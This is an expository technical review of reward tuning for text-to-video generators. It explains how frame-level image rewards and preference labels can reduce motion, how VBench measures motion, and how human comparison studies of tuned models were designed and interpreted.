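# Human evaluation of reward-optimised video generators: detecting lost motion and temporal artefacts

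## Reward tuning of video generators and what can go wrong over time

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Developers first train a base model on a large collection of captioned videos. Many then adjust it to produce a tuned model. They either train it to make clips that score higher on a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate an image or a clip, or train it directly on records of which clips people preferred.

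Reward tuning usually improves some aspect of a video, such as the sharpness of its frames or how closely it follows the prompt. But several popular reward models come from work on still images, so they may miss faults that appear over time. A tuned model can produce clips whose frames look good but in which a dancer barely moves, or her face has become someone else's by the last second. Researchers run human studies to catch such losses, usually by showing people clips from the original and tuned models and asking them to choose between them. Whether a study succeeds depends on its prompts, questions, playback and other design choices, and judging those choices requires knowing how tuning works and what faults it can cause.

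### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models or closely related models. During training, developers mix real clips with random noise in varying proportions and have the network estimate the noise. To generate a video, the sampler starts with an array of pure noise large enough to hold the whole clip. The network estimates the noise in the array, and the sampler removes a portion of it. These two steps repeat, often about 50 times, with the text prompt guiding each round. The array is usually a compressed version of the video, so a decoder then converts it into visible frames.

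In the standard design, the sampler removes noise from all the frames together rather than generating them one after another. Motion emerges from this joint process, so changing the network's weights can alter how much things move even when no motion setting has changed.

Many newer generators use a variant, rectified flow, in which the noisy version of a clip lies on a straight line between the clip and the noise. The network predicts the direction along that line (the "velocity") instead of the noise. The tuning methods below apply to both kinds of generator.

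### Three ways to tune the generator

The most direct method sends the reward's gradient back through the sampler. In *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) generate a clip, decode it, score it with a reward model, and compute how a small change in each pixel would change the score. They then pass this gradient back through the decoder and the denoising network, and adjust the network's weights to raise the reward. To save memory, they go back through only one denoising step and decode only a random subset of the frames. On their training prompts, the average score from an aesthetic predictor, a model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images, rose from 4.61 to 7.31, while two methods without reward gradients reached only 4.63 and 4.71.

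Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs. Each pair holds two clips for one prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and the choice can come from people or from a reward model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, adapted the method to rectified flow. They add noise to both clips and measure how badly the model under tuning predicts the velocity for each, compared with a frozen copy of the base model. Write D for the tuned model's squared error minus the frozen copy's. The loss for a pair is then

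−log σ( −(β/2) × [D(preferred) − D(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the model gets better at reconstructing the preferred clip and worse at reconstructing the rejected one. The constant β limits how far the tuned model may stray from the base model. A direct derivation makes that limit weaker at high noise levels, and Liu and colleagues found that this version led to reward hacking (a rising score without the quality it stands for) and visible artefacts, so they kept β constant. Motion appears nowhere in the formula. It enters only through which clip the raters picked, so any motion bias in the labels, meaning a habit of choosing clean clips that move little, goes straight into the generator.

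Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning first used with language models. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of clips from different random noise. A reward model scores the clips, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the sampling steps behind above-average clips more likely and those behind below-average clips less likely. If four clips score 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6, their relative scores are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 5.30, 5.32, 5.34 and 5.36 give the same relative scores, so a tiny advantage for stiller clips can affect training as much as a large one if it recurs from group to group. These methods need no gradient from the reward, but as Prabhudesai and colleagues point out, they receive only one number for the entire video.

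### Why a frame-level reward is blind to motion

A frame-level reward scores each frame as a separate picture and averages the results. For a clip of T frames,

R = (1/T) × [r(frame 1) + r(frame 2) + … + r(frame T)]

where r is the image score. Addition ignores order, so playing the clip backwards or shuffling its frames leaves R unchanged. Now let m be the highest score that any frame in the clip gets. No frame exceeds m, so the average cannot exceed m either. A new clip that repeats the best frame T times has an average of exactly m. Freezing a clip on its best frame therefore never lowers the reward, and it raises the reward unless every frame already scored the same.

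When a reward averages the scores of individual frames, a video generator can raise it by repeating high-scoring frames. For example, a clip whose four frames score 5.2, 6.0, 5.6 and 4.8 has a reward of 5.4. Showing the second frame four times raises the reward to 6.0 but removes all motion. Showing the second and third frames twice each raises it to 5.8. Repeating only the first frame would lower it to 5.2, which is why *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a repeated frame keeps its own score, which need not match the original clip's mean.

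Although the algebra shows that the reward permits a frozen clip, tuning may not produce one. A moving clip in which every frame scores 6.0 earns the same reward as the frozen one, and a generator trained on real video starts far from producing stills. Prabhudesai and colleagues say that a frame-by-frame objective could collapse into identical or incoherent frames, but report that they did not see this happen. They suspect that the model's original training prevents it.

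There is still some reason to expect a pull towards stillness, because movement can make individual frames look worse. Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, note that fast action brings motion blur and abrupt changes of composition, and both cost a frame points for beauty. They also found that an automatic measure of movement tended to correlate negatively with many of the other quality scores in common use, and they warn that pursuing frame quality or consistency alone can reduce motion. (They select among partly finished clips during generation and leave the weights alone, but the selection follows the same kinds of reward.)

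Frame-level rewards don't penalise stillness, but rewards for temporal similarity favour it. One common measure, subject consistency, uses an image network named DINO to turn each frame into a list of numbers, then averages how closely each frame's list matches those of the first frame and the previous frame. Identical frames match perfectly, so a frozen clip gets the maximum score of 1. When Li and colleagues froze edited videos, the average DINO consistency rose from 0.869 to 1.000.

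The same group then fine-tuned two video pipelines on a composite reward that combined temporal consistency with appearance terms. On one pipeline, motion fell by 28% overall and by 61% on the clips that had moved properly before tuning, while a score for agreement with the text rose. On the other, which was tested on only eight source videos, motion increased by 19%. Because a flawed reward does not determine the outcome by itself, somebody has to look at the clips.

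### What the faults look like

Temporal artefacts are faults that a viewer can find only by watching the clip run, or at least by comparing its frames. A still from the middle may look perfect. The common ones are:

- Flicker: brightness or fine texture pulses from one frame to the next, even where the scene is still.
- Morphing: a shape melts into another shape, as when a hand flows into the cup it holds.
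- Identity change: a person, animal or object turns into a different one, often gradually, with a new face or new markings.
- Stutter: the picture holds, jumps, then holds again, like a video on a bad connection.
- Freezing: movement stops for part of the clip or never starts.
- Slow motion: the action unfolds far too slowly although nobody asked for that, and may not finish before the clip ends.
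- Jitter: the image or part of it trembles, with small shifts that lead nowhere.

These faults affect measurements in different ways, because freezing and slow motion remove change between frames, while flicker and jitter add unwanted change. Tuning can also replace one fault with another. A video with less jitter but a slightly slower walk is arguably an improvement, and viewers may well prefer it. But if the prompt asked for a walk and the tuned model reduces jitter by removing the walk, the result is a failure.

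### Amount, smoothness and naturalness

"Motion quality" covers three different properties. Amount is how much the subject or camera moves. Smoothness is how evenly the movement proceeds from frame to frame. Naturalness is whether the movement looks right for whatever is moving, for example whether feet grip the ground and joints bend the right way. A horse that glides across a field with locked legs has plenty of smooth motion, but it looks unnatural. Handheld footage of a real sprinter has plenty of natural motion but is far from smooth. A photograph shown for five seconds is perfectly smooth but has no motion.

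A reward model can give frozen video a better score for motion quality than moving video. When Li and colleagues scored clips with the motion-quality component of Liu and colleagues' reward model, fully frozen clips averaged higher than the moving originals (−0.13 against −0.65).

Automatic measurement of the first two properties mostly goes back to *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that splits video quality into sixteen dimensions. It is still in use. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) reports all sixteen dimensions and a total score that combines them, but gains in other dimensions can hide a loss of motion in that total.

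VBench's dynamic degree measures the amount of motion in a model's output as the share of its clips labelled non-static. To label a clip, VBench uses an optical-flow program to estimate how far each point in the picture travels between consecutive frames. It averages the largest 5% of these movements, so that a small moving object still counts, and uses the result to label the clip static or non-static.

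To measure motion smoothness, the benchmark deletes every second frame and has an interpolation program fill the gaps. The program assumes that real things move simply over very short intervals. The benchmark then compares the interpolated frames with the deleted ones, pixel by pixel, and gives a higher score for a smaller difference. Huang and colleagues also describe this dimension as a test of whether motion obeys physical law, but the calculation only covers a few neighbouring frames, so the gliding horse would probably score well. A still picture would easily score well too, since a missing frame between two identical ones is simple to reconstruct.

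Generators with higher dynamic degree scores tend to have lower smoothness scores. Among the four generators that Huang and colleagues compared first, VideoCrafter had the highest dynamic degree (89.72%) and the lowest smoothness (91.79%), while LaVie had 49.72% and 96.38%. They suspect that LaVie's fairly static scenes inflated its consistency scores. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later edition, keeps dynamic degree because a completely static video can score well on the other temporal dimensions.

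Reporting dynamic degree helps, but changes in the score are hard to interpret because optical flow records any kind of displacement. Suppose the base model shows a woman standing and talking while the background trembles. The trembling alone may be enough for the clip to count as non-static. If tuning steadies the background, the clip becomes static and the score falls, although viewers would consider the clip improved. Now suppose the prompt asks for a cartwheel and the tuned model shows a woman holding a pose with her arms raised. That clip also becomes static, and the score falls by the same amount. The score can also miss a loss of motion. Because each clip is labelled only as static or non-static, tuning could halve the speed of every runner in the test set without changing the score, provided that the slower clips stay above the threshold. These cases follow from how the benchmark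 defines the measure.

Oshima and colleagues use a different version, which adds up the flow over the whole clip and takes a logarithm. It would register the slower runners but would still count jitter as movement. A paper's "dynamic degree" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was used. No version measures whether anybody wanted the movement that was lost, so someone has to judge that by watching both clips with the prompt in view.

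### Comparing two clips

Researchers usually collect such judgements through pairwise comparisons. A rater sees two clips made from the same prompt, one from each model, and says which is better or that they tie. The answer is an overall preference if the question names no aspect, and an axis rating if it asks about a single aspect, such as which clip contains more movement.

Raters can also score each clip alone, for example from 1 to 5, but comparisons appear to capture finer differences. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators do both, then trained reward models on each kind of label. The models trained on comparisons were consistently more accurate. Liu and colleagues attributed this to raters being able to tell two clips apart even after giving them the same score.

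Huang and colleagues checked VBench against human judgement using pairwise comparisons. For every prompt they drew five clips from each of four generators, which gives 30 comparisons per prompt, and they randomised the order within each pair. Trained annotators had to consider only one dimension when judging a pair. The benchmark's ranking of the generators agreed closely with the human ranking on each dimension. This is decent evidence that VBench can tell apart four quite different systems, but a base model and its tuned version may differ by much less.

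A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Huang and colleagues give each side half a point for a tie, while others leave ties out. If a tuned model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 30, its win rate is 57.5% with ties as half a point, 60% with ties left out, and 45% if only outright wins count. None of these figures shows why raters chose as they did. If the question was simply "which is better?", a tuned model can reach any of them with clips that look cleaner and move less.

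## Why raters can prefer clips that move less

Movement is hard for video generators. A spinning dancer has to be rendered from a new angle in every frame, which gives the network more chances to draw her limbs wrongly than if she barely moved. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) argue in *DenseDPO* that this difficulty distorts the labels developers use for preference tuning.

Developers normally make a pair of clips for labelling by running the sampler twice on the same prompt, starting from independent noise. The two clips tend to differ in layout and motion as well as in quality. One may be clean but nearly still, while the other has the movement described in the prompt but also a distorted limb or some flicker. According to Wu and colleagues, raters often choose the clean one, and a generator tuned on such choices learns to produce less motion. They compare this motion bias to annotators'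 preference for longer answers when rating language models.

### The labels and what tuning on them did

The team, based mainly at Snap Research, started from about 55,000 captioned real videos. They had used a language model to select captions describing demanding movement, such as a figure skater's leap, and to reject slow motion. They took 30,000 of these captions as prompts, generated two 5-second clips for each, and asked people to pick the better clip or declare a tie. Two labellers judged each pair, and a reviewer corrected errors. Roughly two-thirds of the comparisons were ties, and removing them left about 10,000 pairs.

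The instructions gave labellers three criteria to consider: text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. Amount of motion was not on the list, and two of the three criteria favour a still clip. Movement can introduce blur and bent limbs, which lower visual quality, while a clip in which nothing moves is temporally consistent. Text alignment could favour movement, since a skater who never leaves the ice does not match a prompt about a leap, but a labeller might accept a small hop as close enough. Part of the preference for stiller clips may therefore come from the instructions.

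Wu and colleagues infer the bias largely from the results of tuning their generator on these labels with DPO. VBench's dynamic degree fell from 84.16 to 80.25 on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts built around difficult motion, and from 83.69 to 72.55 on MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts that they assembled. The other five VBench scores they report rose on both sets. On MotionBench, for example, imaging quality rose from 56.26 to 61.20 and motion smoothness from 93.56 to 97.43. Averaging the six scores would have hidden the loss, because the average rises from 78.3 to 78.9.

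The drop in dynamic degree on MotionBench is much stronger evidence than the drop on VideoJAM-bench. With five clips per prompt, the score is calculated from 640 clips for VideoJAM-bench and 2,095 for MotionBench. Even if every clip counts as an independent observation, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points on VideoJAM-bench, which is as large as the observed drop. On MotionBench, chance could produce a gap of about 2.5 points, but the score fell by 11.

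A second measure does suggest a real loss of motion on VideoJAM-bench. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model that answers yes-or-no questions about a clip, including whether its motion is "highly dynamic", "dynamic", "not minimal" or "not static". Wu and colleagues used it to compute another dynamic degree score, which fell by 21% (from 0.680 to 0.535). Because the questions are graded, this score can fall when clips slow down without becoming static, a change that VBench's static-or-not label misses.

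Further training alone does not seem to reduce motion. When Wu and colleagues tuned the same generator on the 55,000 real videos without any preference labels, VBench's dynamic degree hardly changed (83.25 on VideoJAM-bench and 84.93 on MotionBench).

### A simple model of the choice

Raters can like movement and still choose the stiller clip most of the time. A small model of the choice between clips A and B makes this easier to see:

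P(A wins) = σ( w₁ × F + w₂ × M )

Here σ is the logistic function, F is how much less faulty A is than B, and M is how much more A moves than B. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much raters care about faults and motion. The formula leaves out ties.

Suppose that A is the stiller clip, with an advantage of +2 in faults and −1.5 in motion, and that raters put a weight of 0.8 on faults and 0.6 on motion (all four numbers are invented). The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 67% that raters choose A, even though they put a positive weight on motion. If both clips were equally clean, the same raters would choose the livelier one 71% of the time.

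The result also depends on the generator. If a better generator halved the stiller clip's advantage in faults to +1, the sum would be −0.1 and the stiller clip would win only about 48% of the time. The same raters following the same instructions could produce labels that suppress motion in one generator but not in another.

A negative correlation between motion and preference is hard to interpret because it can appear even when raters like movement. In the model, the true weight on motion is +0.6. If faults always grow with motion in the same proportion as in the example, a researcher who records only how much each clip moves and which one wins will estimate a weight of about −0.47 and wrongly conclude that raters dislike movement. The estimate is negative because it combines the effect of motion with the effect of the unmeasured faults.

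### What other preference data show

Xu and colleagues fitted a much larger version of this model. They collected human choices on 1,795 pairs of clips from three generators and had their vision-language model answer 64 questions about each clip, coding yes as +1 and no as −1. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted people's choices from the differences between the two clips' answers.

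Wu and colleagues cite these results as showing that human preference correlates negatively with object motion, but the correlations are weak. The correlation with preference is −0.079 for the question of whether an object's motion is highly dynamic, and between −0.009 and −0.024 for the three milder questions. Chance alone can produce values of about ±0.05 in a sample of 1,795 pairs, so only the first result falls outside that range. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the model answered these four questions correctly only 67% to 78% of the time in a separate test, and such errors usually weaken a correlation.

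The fitted weights for object motion are all exactly zero. Xu and colleagues reset every negative weight, which they attributed to overlap between the questions, to zero after each pass through the data. A zero could therefore mean that raters were indifferent to motion or that they disliked it. The regression could still have produced a positive weight but did not, so these data contain no sign that raters rewarded object motion for its own sake.

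All four questions about camera motion correlate negatively with preference (−0.054 to −0.062), yet two of them received small positive weights (0.112 and 0.052) once other qualities entered the calculation. The simple model predicts this change of sign when motion and faults occur together, but two small weights among 64 overlapping questions are weak evidence.

When Xu and colleagues used the reward model's total score to pick training pairs for a generator called CogVideoX-5B, tuning raised the total from 4.303 to 4.515 but cut the dynamic score from 0.053 to 0.034. They then tried a stricter rule, keeping a pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on every dimension. The dynamic score still fell, but only to 0.042. By the published weights, only the two camera questions contribute to this score, so it would not register a runner who slowed down. (Wu and colleagues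 must have combined the answers differently, since their dynamic scores far exceed 0.164, the most that these weights allow.)

Other work supports the idea that motion and faults occur together. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, trained a reward model on public human ratings and found a strong negative correlation between its scores for motion and its scores for other aspects of quality. This correlation does not directly show how people choose. The reward model may have learned a bias from its training labels, or its scores may correctly reflect that clips with more movement look worse.

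Human judgements of realism show a weaker relationship in the same direction. In *PhyMotion* (2026), VBench's dynamic degree had a correlation of −0.135 with people's choices in 1,200 pairs of clips of human movement. However, the raters were judging body structure, balance and naturalness, and dynamic degree is calculated from optical flow, which includes jitter. Some raters may therefore have penalised trembling bodies rather than larger movements.

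### Bias or sound judgement?

Perhaps raters are right to mark down badly executed movement. Most people would prefer a clip of a dancer who sways gently to one of a dancer who grows a third leg in mid-spin. Xu and colleagues' data lend this reading some support, since raters evidently cared about how things moved. Whether an object's movement is completely realistic correlates with preference at +0.338, and the question has a weight of 0.439, the largest of any question outside text alignment.

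However, a clip with hardly any movement can easily pass that question, because little in it could look unrealistic. The positive weight may therefore mean that raters like good movement, that they dislike bad movement, or both.

Preference labels can teach a generator to reduce motion even when the labellers judge soundly and have no bias towards stillness. Suppose a labeller rejects a clip because the dancer has three legs, and the preferred clip also happens to contain less motion. The training pair records only which clip won, not the reason. Over thousands of such pairs, reducing motion is an easy way for the generator to make its clips more like the winners.

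It matters more for a human study, because the remedy depends on the cause. If raters value movement but put faults first, a separate question about motion should reveal what has been lost. If they prefer stillness as such, they may also welcome a tuned model's lifeless clips when those clips have no other advantage. The choice model shows which pairs could tell these cases apart. The table keeps the weight on faults at 0.8 and gives the probability that raters choose clip A:

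| Pair | Raters value motion (weight 0.6) | Raters are indifferent to motion (weight 0) | Raters dislike motion (weight −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is cleaner and moves less (+2, −1.5) | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| A is equally clean and moves less (0, −1.5) | 29% | 50% | 61% |
| A is cleaner and moves equally (+2, 0) | 83% | 83% | 83% |

When the stiller clip is also cleaner, it wins in all three cases, so its win is weak evidence of how raters judge motion. Pairs in which the clips have equal faults but different amounts of motion are far more informative. If raters still chose the stiller clip in such pairs when the prompt was for a cartwheel, that would be good evidence of a bias against motion.

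Such pairs may be hard to find among a generator's own clips because movement introduces faults. A researcher could instead have one group of people rate the faults and the amount of motion in every clip, have a second group choose between the clips, and estimate together how much faults and motion each affect those choices. This would require some pairs in which the clip with more motion also has fewer faults, because otherwise the two effects cannot be separated.

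Another test is whether raters' preferences change with the prompt. Raters should favour movement for "a man does a cartwheel" but not demand it for "a cat sleeping on a windowsill". If they prefer the stiller of two equally clean clips for both prompts, they are ignoring the request.

To find out how much the instructions contribute, researchers could have new raters label some of the same pairs with "amount of requested movement" added to the criteria. If many choices changed, the original instructions would explain much of the preference for less movement. If few did, raters probably consider the faults serious enough to outweigh the missing movement.

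### Matching motion within a pair

Wu and colleagues' own remedy is to generate pairs whose clips move in nearly the same way. They take a real video that matches the prompt and mix it with noise twice, using different noise each time:

starting point = (1 − η) × real video + η × noise

The number η, drawn at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair, sets how much of the mixture is noise. The sampler then removes the noise from both mixtures, skipping the earliest steps, which fix the overall movement. Both clips therefore keep the real video's motion and differ mainly in details such as hands, faces and textures. With η at 0.75, a 40-step sampler runs only 30 steps, so the pairs also take less compute to produce.

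In the choice model, this sets the motion advantage M to roughly zero. Raters can then reward only the cleaner clip, so their choices do not train the generator to reduce motion. The remedy works for tuning regardless of how raters feel about motion, but it cannot measure that preference, as the last row of the table shows.

The results support the explanation that motion and faults were confounded in the independent pairs. Wu and colleagues built the matched pairs from the same 30,000 prompts with the same labelling procedure, and again had about 10,000 pairs after removing ties. After tuning on matched pairs, VBench's dynamic degree was 84.69 on VideoJAM-bench, slightly above the base model. On MotionBench it was 79.95, which recovers about two-thirds of the loss from independent pairs. Both runs used DPO, so DPO alone cannot explain why motion fell so much further with independent pairs.

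Tuning on matched pairs produced lower scores for qualities other than motion than tuning on independent pairs did. On VideoJAM-bench, the VisionReward score for visual quality was 0.341 with matched pairs and 0.371 with independent pairs, and the score for text alignment was 0.843 with matched pairs and 0.867 with independent pairs. Both matched-pair scores were still well above the base model's 0.192 and 0.770. The differences on MotionBench went the same way. In a user study, people saw more motion in videos from the model tuned on matched pairs but rated them lower on the other aspects.

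One likely reason is that clips built from the same video offer less variety to learn from. Wu and colleagues also suspect a side effect of the DPO loss, which pushes the model to reconstruct the rejected clip worse, even though much of that clip may be good and almost identical to the preferred one. If a deformed hand also makes the model's predictions worse elsewhere in the picture, training can amplify those errors and damage parts that were fine.

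They checked the first half of this account on still images. When they blurred a central patch in 5,195 pictures, an open image generator's errors also grew outside the patch, and heavier blur increased them further. This result makes the side effect plausible but does not show that it caused the video generator's loss of quality. Wu and colleagues recovered most of that quality by labelling matched pairs second by second.

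The two clips in a pair also need the same level of noise. When Wu and colleagues gave them different noise levels (η), raters usually preferred the clip that stayed closer to the real video. Training on these pairs reduced the DPO loss quickly but did not improve the generated videos. They suspect that the model learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level instead of what people liked. They suggest that starting both clips from the same image might keep the motion similar while allowing more variety.

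Yang and colleagues keep independent pairs but multiply the preferred clip's part of the training loss by 0.5 + σ(d), where d is the reward model's motion score for the preferred clip minus its score for the rejected one. The weight is 1 if both clips score equally and about 0.62 if the preferred clip scores 2 points lower. This method needs no real videos, but it depends on a reward model that can distinguish wanted movement from jitter.

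Neither remedy works in a study that compares a base model with its tuned version, because matching the motion or discounting the stiller clip would remove the difference the study is meant to detect.

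## Human studies of generators tuned on image rewards

HPSv2 and PickScore, two still-image rewards that teams often use to tune video generators, predict how much people would like a picture, given the picture and its prompt. Both are versions of CLIP, a network that matches images to text, fine-tuned on people's choices between still images, so their preference data includes no judgments of motion. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the number of choices at about 798,000 for HPSv2 and 584,000 for PickScore.

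The five studies in this section tuned generators on image rewards and then asked people to compare the results. Raters usually preferred the tuned model. Only one study asked raters about motion separately, and in the comparison it discusses in most detail, they preferred the original model's motion.

### How well image rewards predict choices between videos

An image reward can be a poor guide to which of two videos people will prefer. *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three datasets of human judgements of generated videos, averaging an image reward over each clip's frames and counting how often people preferred the clip with the higher average. Guessing would match people's preferences half the time. HPSv2 scores matched them 69.5% of the time on one dataset but only 55.7% and 52.8% on the other two, and PickScore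 averaged 59.9% across all three.

The 55.7% comes from VBench's human labels and may somewhat understate how well HPSv2 performs. Each VBench rater judged a single dimension, such as colour, and a general score like HPSv2's need not agree with those judgements.

The same team built VideoRM, a video reward model that adds layers to HPSv2 to combine information across frames. A version trained only on labels from GPT-4V, a vision-language model, averaged 66.4%. Some of the gain may come from training on generated videos rather than from processing frames in order. Either way, a higher image reward is weak evidence that viewers will like a video more.

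### Asking about quality and text match

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a small human study of ModelScope, an openly available text-to-video generator, after tuning it on an HPS reward with their method, VADER. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them clips from the base and tuned models side by side. They asked which video better matched the text and which seemed to be of higher quality.

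The tuned model won 79% of the comparisons on quality, which the paper calls "fidelity", and 61% of those on text match. With 100 independent responses per question, the 95% confidence intervals are about 71% to 87% for quality and 51% to 71% for text match. The paper does not give the number of prompts or raters, and the uncertainty is larger if there were only a few of either.

The study offers little support for the team's remark that frame-by-frame rewards did not make their clips collapse into identical frames. Raters might well have rejected a frozen clip, but nobody asked them whether the clips had less motion than before tuning.

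Prabhudesai and colleagues report no human test of the models tuned on the aesthetic predictor, although that reward rose sharply during tuning. They describe the resulting clips as more artistic, based on examples. This gap is unfortunate because the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, whereas HPSv2 can at least give a low score to a frame in which the requested action is visibly missing.

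Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstructVideo*, also tuned ModelScope on HPSv2, but they describe their questions in more detail. They recruited two raters with research experience in generative models. Of the 100 prompts, 60 described animal species that had appeared during tuning, 20 described new species, and 20 had no animals. The raters could declare a tie. They also compared the tuned model with a version of ModelScope tuned by a rival method, DRaFT.

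| Comparison | Question | InstructVideo wins | Tie | InstructVideo loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ModelScope | Quality | 75.5% | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Against ModelScope | Text match | 28.5% | 57.0% | 14.5% |
| Against DRaFT | Quality | 76.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| Against DRaFT | Text match | 30.0% | 51.5% | 18.5% |

These results against ModelScope are close to VADER's. If each tie counts as half a win, the tuned model scores 83% on quality and 57% on text match. In line with the raters' preferences, the average HPSv2 reward on prompts about the familiar animals rose from 0.251 to 0.272.

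Yuan and colleagues told raters to judge quality by overall visual quality, aesthetic appeal, and how smooth and consistent structure and colour were over time. The last criterion let raters penalise flicker or morphing, but it could also favour a frozen clip.

The question about text match had a better chance of revealing lost motion. Raters judged how well each clip showed the entities, attributes, relationships and motions in the prompt. If a prompt described a running dog and the tuned model's dog stood still, a careful rater should have counted that against the clip. But a dog that walked more slowly than before tuning would still match "a dog walking", and motion was only one of four things to check. More than half of the answers were ties, so the question may have been too coarse to detect small losses of motion.

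Yuan and colleagues encountered temporal faults while developing the method. Rewarding frames densely made motion less continuous, so they sampled one frame from each quarter of the clip. Training on a plain average of those four scores still produced twitching shapes and jittering colours, so they reduced each frame's weight exponentially with its distance from the middle. A frame five places from the centre of a 16-frame clip has less than 1% of the full weight. They illustrate the improvement with clips of a dog in a park, but the raters compared only the finished model with its rivals.

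They also warn of reward overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the clips get worse, so they stopped tuning at 20,000 steps. Ratings of clips from before and after that point would have shown whether raters noticed the decline, and whether they saw it in the motion or only in the picture.

### When tuning also makes the generator faster

Reward tuning sometimes accompanies distillation, which trains a "student" model to generate in a few steps what its "teacher" needs about 50 steps to produce. Comparing the student with the teacher then tests the combined effect of distillation and the reward. Distillation can reduce motion by itself, so the reward may not be why the student's videos have less motion.

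In *T2V-Turbo*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) distilled two teacher models, ModelScope and VideoCrafter2. They rewarded the students with an HPSv2.1 score on six randomly chosen frames and a score from a network that compares the whole video with the prompt. That network was trained for general video understanding, not to predict human preferences.

For the human study, they took 700 prompts from EvalCrafter, a benchmark based on real user data, and hired annotators on Mechanical Turk. Each annotator answered three questions about a pair of clips:

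- "Which video is more visually appealing?"
- "Which video better fits the text description?"
- "Which video do you prefer given the prompt?"

Raters preferred the four-step students to their 50-step teachers and to students distilled without rewards. Raters could consider motion when answering the third question, but their answers do not show whether any did.

VBench's dynamic degree, its share of non-static clips, gives some idea of what happened to motion:

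| Model | From ModelScope | From VideoCrafter2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 66.39 | 42.50 |
| Student without rewards | 46.11 | 42.50 |
| Student with the image reward only | 38.33 | 47.50 |
| Student with the video-text reward only | 55.00 | 25.00 |
| Student with both rewards | 66.39 | 49.17 |

Every score in this table corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 360. With that many clips, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between two models, or more if clips from the same prompt resemble each other. The 8-point drop with the image reward on ModelScope barely exceeds that gap, and the 5-point rise on VideoCrafter2 falls within it. The clearest losses came from distillation without any reward, which lowered the ModelScope student's score by 20 points, and from the video-text reward, which lowered the VideoCrafter2 student's by 17.5. The second loss shows that a reward computed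 on the entire clip doesn't necessarily protect motion.

The human study compared the teachers only with students tuned on both rewards. Those students had a dynamic degree at least as high as their teachers', so by this measure raters probably had no large loss of motion to find. The student distilled from ModelScope with the image reward alone would have been a better test, because its dynamic degree was 28 points below its teacher's. Li, Feng and colleagues assessed that student with VBench and sample clips rather than human raters. Its total VBench score was 79.51, against 75.75 for the teacher, so the total score would not have revealed the loss of motion.

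### The study that asked about motion

*DOLLAR* (2025) combines distillation with tuning on HPSv2 or PickScore. Its human study asked separate questions about visual quality, text alignment, motion and general preference. Raters compared six pairs of models, and the team randomised which clip appeared on the left. The study used 128-frame clips from 946 long VBench prompts, with five clips per prompt. Raters took about 20 to 30 seconds to judge each pair of clips. The published win rates exclude ties.

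The team highlights that people judged the student tuned on PickScore to be worse than its teacher on text alignment, motion and general preference, although the student had the higher total VBench score (82.37 against 80.25). The disagreement is especially clear for text alignment, because the student also scored higher on VBench's semantic score, which measures how well clips match their prompts (77.90 against 73.71).

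This disagreement is between the raters and VBench, and it does not show that PickScore itself ranked the student above the teacher. The raters' verdict on motion matches VBench's dynamic degree scores, which were 75.83 for the student and 99.44 for the teacher. The student's gains on other dimensions offset that loss in the total score.

It is less clear what raters meant by worse motion, because the rating form had a single "motion" category that did not separate how much things moved from how natural the movement looked. *DOLLAR* reports that people tended to reject clips with distorted shapes or unnatural movements, while VBench scores depended more on colour, lighting and image quality. The student's clips may therefore have lost because they moved less, moved unnaturally, or both.

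The comparison also doesn't show that PickScore caused the problem. The finished student combined two distillation methods, and students made with that combination had a dynamic degree of 87.50 or 90.28 before any reward tuning, depending on the settings. The finished student's 75.83 suggests that PickScore lowered it further. But with only one of the distillation methods, the student scored 58.61 without a reward and 94.44 with PickScore. HPSv2 shows the same reversal, with 81.67 when both methods were used and 85.56 when only one was. The same image reward can apparently reduce or increase measured motion depending on the rest of the training.

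A higher dynamic degree score doesn't necessarily mean a better video, either. In another experiment, the team used VBench's dynamic degree as the reward. The score rose as high as 0.97, compared with an average of 0.75 in the training data, but the clips developed a "noise flow" that spoiled the picture. VBench's optical-flow program evidently counted drifting noise as movement. Overoptimisation sometimes began within a few hundred training steps. Researchers who ask raters only which clip contains more movement could have a similar problem, since a rater might reasonably choose the noisy one.

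### An image reward against a video reward

To find out how an image reward affects a video generator, researchers can tune the same base model with the same algorithm and change only the reward. Wu, Huang and colleagues tuned one version of ModelScope on the image reward HPSv2 and another on VideoRM. They generated clips for 100 prompts and asked five annotators which video was better or whether the two were equal. Annotators preferred the version tuned on VideoRM. The team repeated the comparison with its own implementation of InstructVideo's algorithm and got the same result.

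This design separates the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm much better than a comparison with an unrelated generator. However, annotators gave only an overall preference, so they could have chosen the VideoRM version for its movement, for sharper frames or for a closer match to the prompt.

The two rewards also score different clips highest before any tuning. In a separate test, Wu, Huang and colleagues used ModelScope to generate 32 videos for each of 200 prompts and selected each reward's top three. Annotators preferred VideoRM's selections to HPSv2's with an average win rate of 65%, and to PickScore's with 62%.

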